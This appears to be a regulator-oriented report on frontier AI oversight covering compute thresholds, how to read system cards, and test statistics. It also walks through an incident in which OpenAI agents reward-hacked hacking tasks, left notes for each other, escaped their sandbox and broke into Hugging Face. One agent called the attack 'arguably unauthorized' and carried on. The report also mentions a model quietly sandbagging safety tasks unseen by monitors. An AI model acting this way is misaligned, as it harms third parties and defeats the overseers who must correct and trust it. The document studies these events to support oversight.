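A model also depends on the software around it, called *scaffolding*, which lets it search the web, run code, keep notes and act on the results. This makes the model an agent. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) argues that scaffolding can turn a model with modest abilities into a powerful agent. *Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) describes an experiment in which Anthropic had its model Claude run an office vending machine. Claude sold metal cubes below cost and gave steep discounts to employees who asked. Months later, Anthropic tried again with improved models, better oversight tools and a second AI agent as "CEO". The business did much better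 in Anthropic's own offices, but at the *Wall Street Journal* the same system lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation.

Anthropic changed the model and the scaffolding together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed to the improvement. Comparing the two offices is informative, though, because they used the same system and only the surroundings and the people differed. A test result applies to a model with particular tools in a particular setting. After an incident, officials need to know what tools the model had and whether the company had tested it with them.

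Companies can use a model internally before they release it. The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face in July 2026 were mostly copies of a model that the public couldn't use. New York's law, as posted on the State Senate's website, requires large developers to send DIGIT a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use every three months, or on another schedule DIGIT accepts. Their safety frameworks must also cover the decision to use a model "extensively" inside the company. Officials judging a framework should check that its danger thresholds apply from that point, not just from release. The EU's AI Act also covers internal use, with narrow exceptions, but Ansari notes that nobody has worked out in much detail how its duties apply to a model in daily use.

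### After release

Developers keep training models after they go on sale. The European Commission treats everything a company does to its own model after the start of pre-training as part of one "lifecycle", and the company must keep assessing the risks throughout. New York requires a new public report for a "substantially modified" version, but each large developer sets its own criteria for what is substantial in its framework. Officials reviewing a framework should check these criteria closely, since loose ones would let a company change a model a great deal without publishing a new report.

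The amount of computation used to update a model is a poor guide to whether the update matters. Erben and colleagues examined one post-training step that the research institute AllenAI applied to Tülu 405B, a model it built on Llama. The step took about 5×10²⁰ operations, roughly one eighty-thousandth of the original training, and raised overall test scores only a little, from 58.2 to 61.2. But they warn that steps that use so little computation can greatly improve specific abilities, including ones that regulators worry about.

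Some developers publish a model's weights for anyone to download. People who have the weights can fine-tune the model, typically with less than 1% of the computation used in pre-training, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026). They can train away its refusals and run it without the filters and monitoring that the developer uses on its own servers. The AI Office can ask a company to recall a model, but the company can't retrieve copies that people have already downloaded. For these models, the decision to release therefore deserves the most scrutiny. When a model stays on the company's servers, officials can still ask for changes months later, as long as someone is monitoring it.

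Gardhouse and colleagues think the AI Act is badly suited to agents because it assumes that a model has clear boundaries when it reaches the market and that its risks stay fairly stable. The lifecycle duties partly address this criticism by requiring companies to keep assessing the most advanced models. But they don't specify when the AI Office should review a model again, and customers can connect new tools to a model without any further training by the developer. An official who reviews a model only at launch will miss the developer's later training, the scaffolding customers add and, if the weights are public, any changes other people make to them.

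### Counting the computation

The laws use computation to pick out the models that need this attention. Most large language models use a design called the transformer, and for these there is a simple estimate:

**operations ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens**

The 6 is roughly the number of operations that training takes per parameter for each token. Running a token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and working out how to adjust the parameters takes about four more.

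Suppose a company trains a model with a trillion parameters (10¹²), all of them active, on 20 trillion tokens (2×10¹³). At roughly 6 operations per parameter per token, training takes about 1.2×10²⁶ operations. That exceeds both the 10²⁵ threshold above which the EU presumes that a model poses systemic risk and the 10²⁶ thresholds in California and New York.

The word "active" matters because many models use a *mixture of experts*, in which each token passes through only some parts of the network. If only 100 billion of the trillion parameters are active for each token, the estimate falls to 1.2×10²⁵, which exceeds the EU threshold but not the American ones. A company could tell the press that both models have a trillion parameters.

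The formula is accurate enough to catch published errors. For Llama 3.1 405B it gives 3.8×10²⁵, against 4.06×10²⁵ from a more detailed calculation, according to Erben and colleagues. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* says that no current model met the 10²⁶ threshold and that the threshold was several orders of magnitude above existing models. But Llama 3.1, released in 2024, was already within a factor of three of it. A model several orders of magnitude below the threshold, at around 10²³, would have about a billion parameters by the European Commission's estimate, which is tiny by frontier standards.

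Officials can check a company's figure by a second method, multiplying the number of chips by the seconds they ran, their top speed, and the share of that speed they reached. An Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform close to 10¹⁵ operations a second. If 100,000 of them run for 35 days at 40% of top speed, they perform about 1.2×10²⁶ operations, the same as in the first example.

The share of top speed is the least certain part of the estimate, usually between 20% and 60% for language models. At 20% those chips would perform only 6×10²⁵ operations, and at 60% they would perform 1.8×10²⁶, so an official who had only the cloud company's bill couldn't tell whether the run had passed the American threshold. The share is even lower during reinforcement learning, for which Epoch AI assumes 5% to 20% in its estimates.

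Erben and colleagues recommend asking companies for both figures. In a comparison of 23 pairs of estimates, the two methods differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They suggest treating a gap of more than tenfold as evidence that a company has broken the rules. That would catch gross under-reporting, but a company that halved its figure would probably escape notice. The European Commission accepts an error of 30% either way, so a company could honestly report 9×10²⁴ when the true figure was 1.17×10²⁵. Such precision matters only near a threshold, and many frontier models will not be close to one.

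### What each law includes

A company can get the arithmetic right and still reach the wrong total by leaving out a stage of training. Suppose a developer uses 8×10²⁵ operations for pre-training and later adds 3×10²⁵ of reinforcement learning, for a total of 1.1×10²⁶. The EU rules apply because of the pre-training alone, but the model passes the American threshold only if the reinforcement learning counts, as it does in both states. In New York, a developer that planned both stages would be covered from the start of training, because the state's definition includes the computing power that a developer "intends to use". An official who asked only about "the training run" might be told 8×10²⁵ and wrongly conclude that the model is below the American threshold.

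| Does this computation count? | EU | California and New York |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | Yes | Yes |
| Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the same developer | Yes | Yes |
| Using a model to generate private training data | Yes, even for data the company discards | The laws don't mention it |
| Training a larger model that teaches this one | No | The laws don't mention it |
| Safety tests and experiments that yield only lessons for the staff | No | The laws don't mention it |

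Generating private training data can account for a large share of the computation used to build a model. Erben and colleagues give the example of AlphaGo Zero, which Google DeepMind trained to play the board game Go by having it play against itself. Generating each move took about 5.4×10¹³ operations, while learning from that move took about 10¹¹. Counting only the learning would miss more than 99% of the total.

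The American laws leave another gap when two companies share the work. Suppose a second company downloaded the model and did the 3×10²⁵ operations of reinforcement learning. New York defines a frontier developer by the computing power that "the person has used, or intends to use". On the most natural reading, neither company has used enough to be covered, even though the finished model took 1.1×10²⁶ operations. California's definition has the same structure. In the EU, by contrast, a company that modifies somebody else's model takes on a provider's duties if it uses more than a third of the original training computation, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*. A third of 8×10²⁵ is about 2.7×10²⁵, so the second company would take on those duties.

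### Why computation is only a proxy

Regulators would rather set the threshold by what a model can do, but they often learn that only after training or even release (Belfield, 2024, *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*). They can know the amount of training computation in advance, and it has tended to rise with ability. It is also so expensive that a threshold spares small firms. Toner and Fist, summarising workshops on how to define frontier AI, thought thresholds useful but incomplete, and worried about avoidance. American banks, for example, must report transactions above $10,000, and many people split large payments into smaller ones to avoid this.

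The link between computation and ability can weaken even when developers don't cheat, because training keeps getting more efficient. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI very likely used less computation to train GPT-5, its flagship model of August 2025, than GPT-4.5, although GPT-5 did better on many tasks. OpenAI had put more effort into post-training a smaller model. If the tenfold saving in pre-training held for the first worked example, a developer could match the model in that example with about 1.2×10²⁵ operations and avoid the American thresholds. Epoch calls the tenfold figure rough, and it expected OpenAI's next flagship model to use more computation than GPT-4.5 once the easy gains from reinforcement learning ran out. Using more computation may also bring little improvement. xAI pre-trained Grok 4 on more data than any earlier model, but evaluators didn't find it markedly better than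 smaller rivals, according to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*.

*Distillation* is another way around a threshold on training computation. A developer trains a small model to imitate a large one, and the small model gains much of the large one's ability with a fraction of the computation. New York's original law covered any model distilled from a frontier model, but the legislature removed that clause in 2026, as Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) explains. At the same time, it dropped the condition that a covered model must have cost more than $100 million to train. The EU also doesn't count the computation used to train the large model towards the small model's total.

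A company can also use more computation when the model runs. A model can write out a long chain of reasoning before it answers, or answer many times and keep the best attempt. Ansari suggests that heavy use of these methods might give a model trained with 10²⁴ operations an ability that would otherwise need 10²⁶. His figures are illustrative, not measured, but none of the legal thresholds he surveyed includes computation at run time. An official therefore can't infer from the training figure what a model will do for a customer who pays for it to work on a problem all night. Ansari also reviewed 20 ways to monitor or control models while they run. Companies already sell or use the underlying technology for 15 of them, but he judged none adequate against a state-backed operator determined to evade it.

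Erben and colleagues defend thresholds as a way to choose 10 to 20 models for close review, and recommend that the EU raise its own to 10²⁶. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) gave a middle estimate of 77 models above 10²⁵ by the end of 2026, about two for each member of the AI Office's safety team, and 24 above 10²⁶. For the end of 2028, the forecast was 165 and 81. If that is right, even the higher threshold will soon cover far more than 20 models, and somebody will have to raise it or choose among them.

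This makes the judgement of officials more important, at least in the EU. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk, on its own initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel, and it can accept a company's argument that a model above the threshold isn't among the most capable. New York's definition depends on the computation figure, so if DIGIT's staff noticed a dangerous model below it, their clearest option would be to recommend a change to the law in their annual report.

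### What a regulator can leave to others

Much of what AI engineers know has little bearing on any of these decisions. An official can safely not know:

- how to write or debug training code
- how the layers of a network connect, or how a mixture of experts chooses which parts to use
- how engineers set the size and speed of the adjustments to the weights
- how thousands of chips exchange data, or how developers recover when some of them fail

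These choices matter to regulators through their effects, which show up elsewhere. Better training code produces a more capable model, which good tests should reveal (reading those tests is a separate subject). Faster chips change the computation figure that the company has to report. Catching Madoff likewise didn't require the SEC to have anyone who could trade options. Erben and colleagues recommend the chip-based method as the regulator's main measure partly because it doesn't require details of a company's design, which developers guard as trade secrets.

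Details of a model's design can matter to a regulator, just as they did with the 737 MAX, whose fatal weakness was software that relied on one sensor. Counting all the parameters in a mixture of experts when only a tenth are active makes an estimate of training compute ten times too high. Experts also disagree about how to count the compute for a model assembled from others. If a company combined ten models, each trained with 10²⁵ operations, into a single mixture of experts, Erben and colleagues would count only the largest and get 10²⁵, while the European Commission's guidelines appear to require the sum, 10²⁶. When a company argues that its model doesn't belong among the most advanced, the Commission strongly advises it to submit the architecture, the number of parameters and the training techniques, so the AI Office needs someone who can understand them.

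These cases do occur, but an official can learn to recognise the signs: a figure close to a threshold, two estimates that don't match, or a company contesting its classification. A specialist can then do the reading, and it probably doesn't matter much whether that specialist is a colleague or an outsider without ties to the company. The official needs to ask whether the parameter count is active or total, and whether the company built the model from earlier ones, because otherwise nobody would know that a specialist was needed.

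## What must a regulator know to read a company's safety evidence?

Officials can use the computation figure to pick out models that deserve a closer look, but not to tell how dangerous those models are. For that they mostly depend on documents the developer writes, namely the system card that accompanies a new model and, when something goes wrong, an incident report. An official who has never tested a model can't repeat the experiments behind these documents. But many misleading safety claims have simple flaws, which a person with no engineering background can find by asking the right question.

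OpenAI's recent models are good examples because outsiders have also tested them. The company released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and GPT-6.2 Astra in mid-November.

### How hard did the testers try?

A test score depends on both the model and the people testing it. *Elicitation* is the effort testers make to bring out a model's full ability, through prompts, tools, extra training and repeated attempts. A capable model can look harmless if testers make little effort.

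A model's test score can depend on the setup used to run the test. A clear example is ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games unrelated to danger, in which players must work out the rules and the goal. In November 2026, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on it, but only with a setup adapted to OpenAI's models (Faisal, *ARC Prize 2026*, 2026). On the standard setup it scored 70.3%, according to figures from the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

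The two setups differ in the scaffolding around the model, usually called a *harness*. The standard harness lets a model carry forward notes that it chooses to keep, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. OpenAI had learned in July how much such details matter. Its staff were puzzled that GPT-5.6 Sol, which had solved open problems in mathematics, did so badly on simple games. The model's score tripled after they turned on two settings, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). One setting let the model keep its earlier reasoning, and the other condensed the earlier parts of a long session so that the model could carry on. With both on, GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

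Companies naturally advertise their better scores. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the standard harness and 99.9% with an adapted one, and OpenAI's announcement highlighted the 99.9%, according to EconoTimes. In *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, Constantin (2026) credited the harness for the result. That seems to give the model slightly too little credit, at least if the adapted harness works like the July settings, which only preserved and condensed the model's reasoning and did not solve any puzzles for it.

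A regulator comparing companies should use the standard number, because every model gets the same help. For judging danger, the higher number is usually better, as long as a determined user could build the same setup. The July settings were options in OpenAI's API, the service through which other developers run its models, so any of those developers could have turned them on.

Suppose a company's safety framework requires extra safeguards once a model scores 80% on a test of some dangerous skill. If the gap between harnesses were as large as it was for GPT-6.2 Astra, the model could score 70% with the company's ordinary harness and 100% with a customer's better one. The company could then honestly report a score below the threshold and release the model without the extra safeguards.

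The company's motives also differ between the two kinds of test. OpenAI investigated its low puzzle score because it expected and wanted a high one. A low score on a test of hacking or bioweapons skill is convenient, so staff have much less reason to look for a missing setting. An official can ask whether the team that tested for dangerous skills used the same tools and settings as the team that produced the advertised scores.

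A good system card describes the tools the model had, the number of attempts, the time or money allowed for each attempt, and whether the testers removed the model's trained refusals. It also helps to know how the score changed as the budget grew. If the score was still climbing when the testers stopped, it reflects their budget more than the model's ability. An official can see this from a chart of score against budget without understanding the test. If the company has no such chart, the official should ask why the testers stopped when they did.

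### How sure is the number?

Suppose a company reports that its model failed all 50 attempts at a dangerous task. The model may still be able to do it, because a model that succeeds occasionally could easily fail 50 times in a row. A regulator can use a short calculation to estimate how often it might really succeed.

Call the true success rate *p*. The chance of failing one attempt is 1 − *p*, so the chance of failing all 50 is (1 − *p*)⁵⁰. Statisticians usually treat a result as surprising if it had less than a 5% chance of happening. So we look for the success rate at which 50 straight failures would have exactly a 5% chance:

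**(1 − p)⁵⁰ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/50) ≈ 0.058**

If a model fails all 50 attempts at a task, that result isn't surprising enough to rule out a true success rate of 5.8%, or about 58 successes in 1,000 attempts. The true rate may well be zero, but the test can't distinguish zero from 5.8%.

| Attempts, all failures | Highest true success rate still plausible (95% confidence) |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
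| 50 | 5.8% |
| 500 | 0.6% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

An easy shortcut is to divide 3 by the number of attempts. For 50 attempts this gives 6%, which is accurate enough for discussion.

Whether 5.8% matters depends on how many times someone can try. If each attempt had a 5.8% chance of success, someone who tried 50 times would have a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. That is a serious weakness for a hacking tool, where a failed attempt costs a few dollars, but it may not be for a task that takes a laboratory and six months per attempt.

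The calculation applies directly to a claim OpenAI made for GPT-6 Astra. The company tested whether a model given a difficult or impossible task would go beyond the target it had permission to attack. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time and Astra 0%. That drop is a real improvement at almost any sample size, but the official should ask how many trials there were, because the percentage alone doesn't show how rare the behaviour now is. After 50 trials with no cases, it might still happen once in 17 attempts, and after 3,000, perhaps once in 1,000. That difference would matter to a company that runs thousands of agents every day, and to others its agents could affect.

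OpenAI has described GPT-5.6 Sol's 48% as the rate "without production safeguards", so a regulator would also need to know whether both models were tested under the same conditions.

OpenAI also describes a larger test, a simulation based on more than 54,000 of its own tasks for Codex, its coding agent. If a model misbehaved once in 10,000 tasks, a simulation of that size would almost certainly catch it, while a 50-trial test would miss it more than 99% of the time.

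The formula is valid only if the attempts are independent and resemble what users will do. Fifty attempts with one prompt give little evidence about other prompts. Fifty different tasks with one attempt each are better for judging how broad an ability is, but they don't show whether repeated attempts at a task would succeed. An official should find out which design the company used, but doesn't need to settle which one is right.

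Small samples also make comparisons unreliable. In spring 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tested two versions of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview on a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. The newer version finished it in 6 of 10 attempts and the older one in 3 of 10, according to *Claude Mythos Solves 32-Step AISI Hack In 6 Of 10 Attempts*. This doubling is weak evidence of improvement. If the two versions were equally good and had nine successes between them, luck alone would produce a gap at least this large, in one direction or the other, more than a third of the time. On AISI's hardest hacking exercises, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 71.4% and Mythos Preview scored 68.6%. AISI described these results as within the margin of error, according to ProPakistani's *GPT 5.5 Reportedly Ahead of Anthropic’s Hyped Up Mythos in Cybersecurity Test* (2026), although the headline put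 GPT-5.5 ahead.

Some differences between two models' scores are too large to be due to chance. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by the security testing company Irregular, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 hacking challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol. Two equally good models would almost never differ by that much on so many challenges.

The doubling from 3 to 6 may matter less to a regulator than whether the model can complete the attack at all, and the older Mythos had already shown that it could by completing it three times.

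### What were the conditions?

On 1 December 2026 AISI published the results of its hardest hacking test so far in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. Zero Energy is a *cyber range*, a simulated computer network that a model must break into. It imitates the network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. AISI built it with the security company SpecterOps, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) helped to review the design. AISI's earlier ranges contained a weak route that the builders planted for the model to find, but this one had none.

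GPT-6.2 Astra broke in on all 12 attempts without human help. GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11 runs that finished, and an infrastructure fault cut short a twelfth. GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) gives a median of 15.4 hours and $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra, and 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. By the same arithmetic as before, 12 successes in 12 attempts mean that GPT-6.2 Astra's true success rate on this one network is probably at least 78%.

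That last qualification matters because some of the test conditions made the test easier than a real attack and others made it harder. AISI's staff published a long list of these conditions, which is a good sign in a tester.

| Condition | Effect compared with an attack on a real company |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's cyber safeguards off | Easier than using the public product |
| Automated protection, but no security team watching or responding | Easier |
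| A setup error gave the models extra access at the start | Easier than starting outside the network |
| One built-in Windows protection off, and updates from before September 2026 | Easier than against a fully protected, up-to-date network |
| Small network, with no cloud services or real users | Mixed: fewer ways in, but less to search |
| No internet access | Probably harder |
| No human helping the model | Harder |

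AISI had meant the models to start outside the protected part of the network, but a configuration mistake let them reach internal systems directly, though still without passwords. According to Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026), AISI regards the result as a test of "assumed compromise", in which the attacker already has a foothold, and will test the two starting points separately in the next version. So AISI has weaker evidence than it planned about whether the models can break in from outside. Its evidence about what they can do once inside still looks good, and real intruders often get that far.

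AISI's test showed that the model has the skill to carry out an attack like this, at a price almost any criminal could afford. For a company to suffer such an attack, someone would also have to want to attack it, get the model to cooperate, and avoid being caught by its security team for long enough to do damage. AISI tested none of that, and it didn't measure how much the model would help a human hacker. An official who told ministers that anyone with a ChatGPT subscription could now break into a real company would be badly overstating the evidence.

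The result is still relevant even though the safeguards were off. Testers have to remove safeguards to learn what a model can do, because otherwise they measure the safeguards instead. OpenAI gives a smaller group of approved security users a more permissive version than the public gets, with monitoring. And when a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can strip its safeguards. In AISI's 2025 tests, models with public weights were 6 to 10 months behind the leading ones. That gap has since narrowed, though AISI warns that this doesn't predict whether they will match the most recent jumps. The test may therefore roughly indicate what people will eventually be able to download, though nobody knows when. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026) treats the progress as a change in risk for every organisation.

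Press coverage can also mislead. AISI took five months to build the network, and the quickest of the 12 runs took five hours. Some reports wrongly said the model had done in five hours what took humans five months. Nobody had timed a human team trying to break in, as Thesis9 points out.

Officials also need to know which version of the model the testers used. AISI tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release, and OpenAI told the *Guardian* that it then tightened the safeguards for higher-risk cybersecurity requests. The released model presumably kept the skill that AISI measured, but the result can't be used to judge the new safeguards, which weren't in place during the test.

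### Why a passed test is weaker evidence than a failed one

In safety testing, a model "passes" when it doesn't do the dangerous thing. GPT-5.6 Sol passed the Zero Energy test, and the two Astra models failed it. The Astra models broke into the network, which shows that they can. Sol's pass is harder to interpret. Sol may lack the skill, but AISI's staff acknowledged that it might have succeeded with more time, a larger budget or different prompting. Test conditions can have a large effect, as in the ARC-AGI-3 case, where a model tripled its score when OpenAI changed two settings.

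Models may also behave differently when tested. Kovacs reports in *OpenAI Finds GPT-6 Astra Quietly Holding Back on Internal Red-Teaming, Exploit Tasks* (2026) that OpenAI found the model had quietly underperformed on some safety research tasks, and that the company's monitors mostly missed it.

AISI asks readers to treat its results as "a floor, not a ceiling", which is a good rule for nearly all tests of dangerous abilities. A company that wants to use a low score to argue that its model is safe also has to provide evidence that the testers tried hard, that more effort didn't raise the score, and that people using different methods got similar results.

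The asymmetry has an exception. A model can get a high score without the skill in question, for example because the answers were in its training data or it found a way to cheat. During the July 2026 evaluation that ended in the Hugging Face intrusion, most of the OpenAI agents worked out the correct answers to their tasks from material online instead of solving the tasks as intended. Their scores would have overstated the skill being tested, although the way they got the answers was not reassuring. Officials should therefore check a dangerous result quickly for shortcuts before acting on it, and keep the model off sale in the meantime if they have the legal power.

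### What is the evidence about?

A system card usually mixes evidence about what a model can do, the measures that stop it, and how the company makes decisions. It is easy to answer a concern about one of these with evidence about another.

*Capability evidence* shows what the model can do when someone is trying to get the most out of it. Irregular's 86 solved challenges and AISI's 12 successful break-ins are examples. Testers should remove the safeguards for these tests, and a high score is a cause for concern.

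*Safeguard evidence* concerns how well the protections work, so testers must leave them on and attack them. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5% of requests in its tests of jailbreaks for cyberattacks, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. That is a large improvement, but 8.5% of such requests still get through. If each request had an independent 8.5% chance, someone who tried ten different ones would succeed at least once 59% of the time. For GPT-5.6 Sol, the same calculation gives more than 99%. Real attempts aren't independent, because people learn from failed attempts, and the company may notice them and apply stricter limits to their accounts, as OpenAI says it does for accounts it assesses as higher risk. The refusal rate measures only the first layer of protection, so the official should also ask what happens to the requests that get past it.

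A company may say that a model is safe to release because it refuses harmful requests, but refusals don't show what the model is capable of. If the model is very capable, its safety depends on its safeguards, and the company needs to show that they hold up against skilled people who have days to try to get around them. The refusal rate is nearly irrelevant for a model with public weights.

*Process evidence* concerns what the company decided, who decided it, and whether it followed its own rules. OpenAI sets a "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its safety framework. A model reaches it if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected critical systems, or if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. Before GPT-6 Astra came out, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that the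 model had reached this threshold. In November it wrote in the GPT-6.2 system card that those models met the threshold, and AISI considers its own test to support that rating, as Thesis9 reports.

Officials can check, without technical help, whether a company's safety framework requires it to act when it "cannot rule out" danger, which puts the burden of proof on safety, or only when it has confirmed danger. A company that waits for confirmation will treat every test that fails to find danger as permission to continue, which is a poor policy if such results are weak evidence of safety.

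Lawyers and auditors know process best, and in New York it is also what the attorney general can enforce. But a company can follow a good process and still build a dangerous product. OpenAI seems to have followed a sensible procedure in rating Astra as Critical, and the model can still break into a hardened network. The rating is useful only if it triggers safeguards that work, so an official has to go back to the safeguard evidence to check whether it does.

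### Reading an incident report

Incident reports cover problems a company didn't expect, which its system cards may omit because they cover what the company looked for. The intrusion into Hugging Face in July 2026 is unusually well documented, because both companies published accounts and outsiders investigated. New York's law would require little more than a short, plain statement, so officials there will often start with much less information.

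OpenAI's agents were working on ExploitGym, a difficult set of hacking exercises, when they left their isolated test environment and searched other companies' systems for the answers. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) gives dates that considerably change how the incident should be understood.

| Date (2026) | Event | Who knew at the time |
|---|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in training leaves a note for other agents in a shared internal service | Apparently nobody |
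| Late May | Agents reach the internet without permission | One internal team sees some of this |
| 4–5 July | Heavy agent activity knocks out the service, and OpenAI opens a security incident | Security staff, but the leaders of the response don't know what the notes mean |
| 8 July | OpenAI has rebuilt the service, and agents get back to the internet | Apparently nobody |
| 10–12 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face finds out within days |
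| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an intrusion by an AI agent system | The public |
| 19–20 July | An alert leads OpenAI to the agents, and it links them to Hugging Face | OpenAI |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces its involvement | The public |

*The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English* describes about 17,600 recovered actions in a campaign of roughly four and a half days. OpenAI's timeline covers ten weeks. Both are accurate, because the first describes the attack on Hugging Face and the second also includes everything that led up to it. An official who saw only the four-and-a-half-day figure might think the problem began and ended in July.

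Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company detected the intrusion itself and analysed it largely with its own AI tools. OpenAI, whose agents caused the intrusion, sent its alert three days after that public announcement. The victim finding the problem first should worry a regulator more than the intrusion itself, because the next victim may be less able to detect an intrusion.

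**How long did detection take?** The alert that exposed OpenAI's agents came 68 days after the first note between them and nine days after they first used other people's Hugging Face accounts. But a team at OpenAI had seen agents leaving notes and using the internet in late May, about eight weeks before the alert. The people handling the July outage didn't know about this or didn't understand its importance. The SEC had the same problem with Madoff, as did the car safety regulator with the ignition switch, because the people who made the decisions were not the ones who had the facts.

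If New York's 72-hour rule had applied, the delay would have made it hard to determine when the 72 hours began. OpenAI's leaders might say they began on 20 July, when they connected their agents to Hugging Face. A prosecutor might argue for 5 July, when the company opened a security incident, or even for late May. An official can't settle this from a report that gives only one date, so it helps to ask when the first sign appeared, when anyone at the company saw it, and when someone with authority understood it.

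**Did the fix address the cause?** If OpenAI had filed a report on 8 July, it might reasonably have said that unusual activity had caused an outage in an internal service, that staff had closed a known weakness and removed exposed passwords, and that the service was working again. All of this would have been true, but staff had repaired the service without understanding why the agents were attacking it, and the agents got around the repair the same day. A company that explains only which weakness it closed hasn't yet explained the incident. The official should ask what the model was trying to do and what would stop it from doing the same thing through a different weakness.

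In August OpenAI gave a fuller answer. Its agents had learned in training to cheat by probing their surroundings, and they rarely gave up on a task. Of the 898 ExploitGym tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model before the incident. Those tasks made up only 22% of the total but 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed in their notes, which is persuasive evidence that impossible tasks drove the behaviour.

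**What else could be affected?** The agents also got into an application that a customer was running on Modal, another cloud company. OpenAI reported a flaw to JFrog, which makes the internal service's software, and other users of that software might have had the same flaw. Most importantly, agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, a model already on sale, repeated part of the intrusion and copied some private test data into a public dataset, so the weakness was not limited to the unreleased model. OpenAI later found that Sol, without production safeguards, went beyond its target 48% of the time, which is consistent with this.

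Hugging Face reported on 16 July that it had found unauthorised access to some internal datasets and several passwords and keys, and that it hadn't finished checking whether partners' or customers' data had been exposed. An honest early report, like this one, states both what the company has found and what it is still checking. An official who reads "no evidence of harm" should ask whether the company has finished looking.

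Early accounts of agents' motives also tend to change. Two weeks after the disclosure, Fortune (2026) suggested that the models hadn't known they were hacking, and quoted a Hugging Face employee who thought that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". But in one of the records OpenAI published in August, an agent noted that attacking Hugging Face was "arguably unauthorized", weighed this against reaching its goal, and carried on. Many agents were involved, so each description may be true of some of them. A regulator should ask for the agents' own records rather than settle for a summary of their intentions.

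OpenAI's proposed remedies deserve the same scrutiny as its test results. The company improved its monitoring software using what it had learned from the incident, then used it to search old records for similar behaviour. This is a good way to find out what happened, but doing well on the case the monitor was adjusted to catch doesn't establish how well it would catch a new kind of misbehaviour. OpenAI also designed the test on which GPT-6 Astra scored 0% with the Hugging Face incident in mind, so the result is better evidence that this accident won't recur than that a different one won't happen.

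Outside investigators help here. The security company CrowdStrike advised OpenAI, and two research groups, METR and Redwood Research, published their own report on the models' behaviour the same day as OpenAI's. How much weight a regulator should give such checks depends on who does them and what they can see.

Public testers also have accidents. In August 2026 AISI reported that agents it was testing had acted against real people, beyond what their task allowed. AISI had given the agents internet access to imitate a real attacker's tools. It paused its riskiest hacking tests, and resumed most of its evaluations around the start of October with tighter internet controls and live monitoring, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026). Safer tests can be less realistic, which is another reason to treat a model's score on an isolated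 network as a minimum estimate of its abilities.

### A list of questions

An official could work through these questions in an afternoon with a system card or incident report. Some companies will have good answers to all of them. The right-hand column lists answers that an official shouldn't try to judge alone.

| Question | Call for expert help if... |
|---|---|
| **For a system card** | |
| Which version did you test, and did you train it further afterwards? | The version on sale differs from the one tested, and the company argues that the difference doesn't matter |
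| What tools, time and money did the model have for each attempt? | It had less than a paying customer could give it, or the score was still rising when testing stopped |
| Did the same people and settings produce your dangerous-skill scores and your advertised scores? | The advertised scores had better tools |
| How many attempts were there, and how many succeeded? | The company gives only a percentage, or it relies on zero successes in fewer than a few hundred attempts |
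| Were the safeguards on or off? | Safeguards were on in a test of ability, or off in a test of safeguards |
| What made the test easier or harder than real life? | The company lists no limits, or all of them point in the direction that suits it |
| What would a failed test have looked like, and what would you have done? | Nobody set a threshold beforehand, or staff moved it after seeing the result |
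| Who outside the company has repeated the result? | Nobody has, or outsiders got a noticeably different result |
| **For an incident report** | |
| When was the first sign, who saw it, and when did someone in charge understand it? | The dates are weeks apart, or the company gives only one |
| Who found the problem? | A victim, a journalist or a customer found it first |
| What was the model trying to do, and can we see its records? | The company offers a summary of the model's intentions without the records |
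| Does the fix change the model's behaviour, or only close the route it used? | It only closes the route, or the same behaviour returned after an earlier fix |
| Which other models, customers and suppliers could have the same weakness? | A model on sale shares the training or tools of the one involved, or the company hasn't finished checking |

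## How can people who are not experts judge technical claims?

An official who asks a company the right questions still has to judge the answers, which usually come from fluent and confident people. This is harder when two experts contradict each other. Sociologists have studied how well an outsider can learn to follow a technical field by talking to its experts, and philosophers have asked what someone who can't follow the field might do instead.

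### A sociologist among physicists

Harry Collins, a sociologist at Cardiff University, began interviewing physicists in 1972 about gravitational waves, which are tiny ripples in space and time. From the mid-1990s to the mid-2000s he went to nearly every conference in the field and talked physics with the researchers over coffee and dinner. He couldn't do a calculation, help build a detector or contribute to a paper, but he thought he understood the work well enough to make reasonable technical judgements about it.

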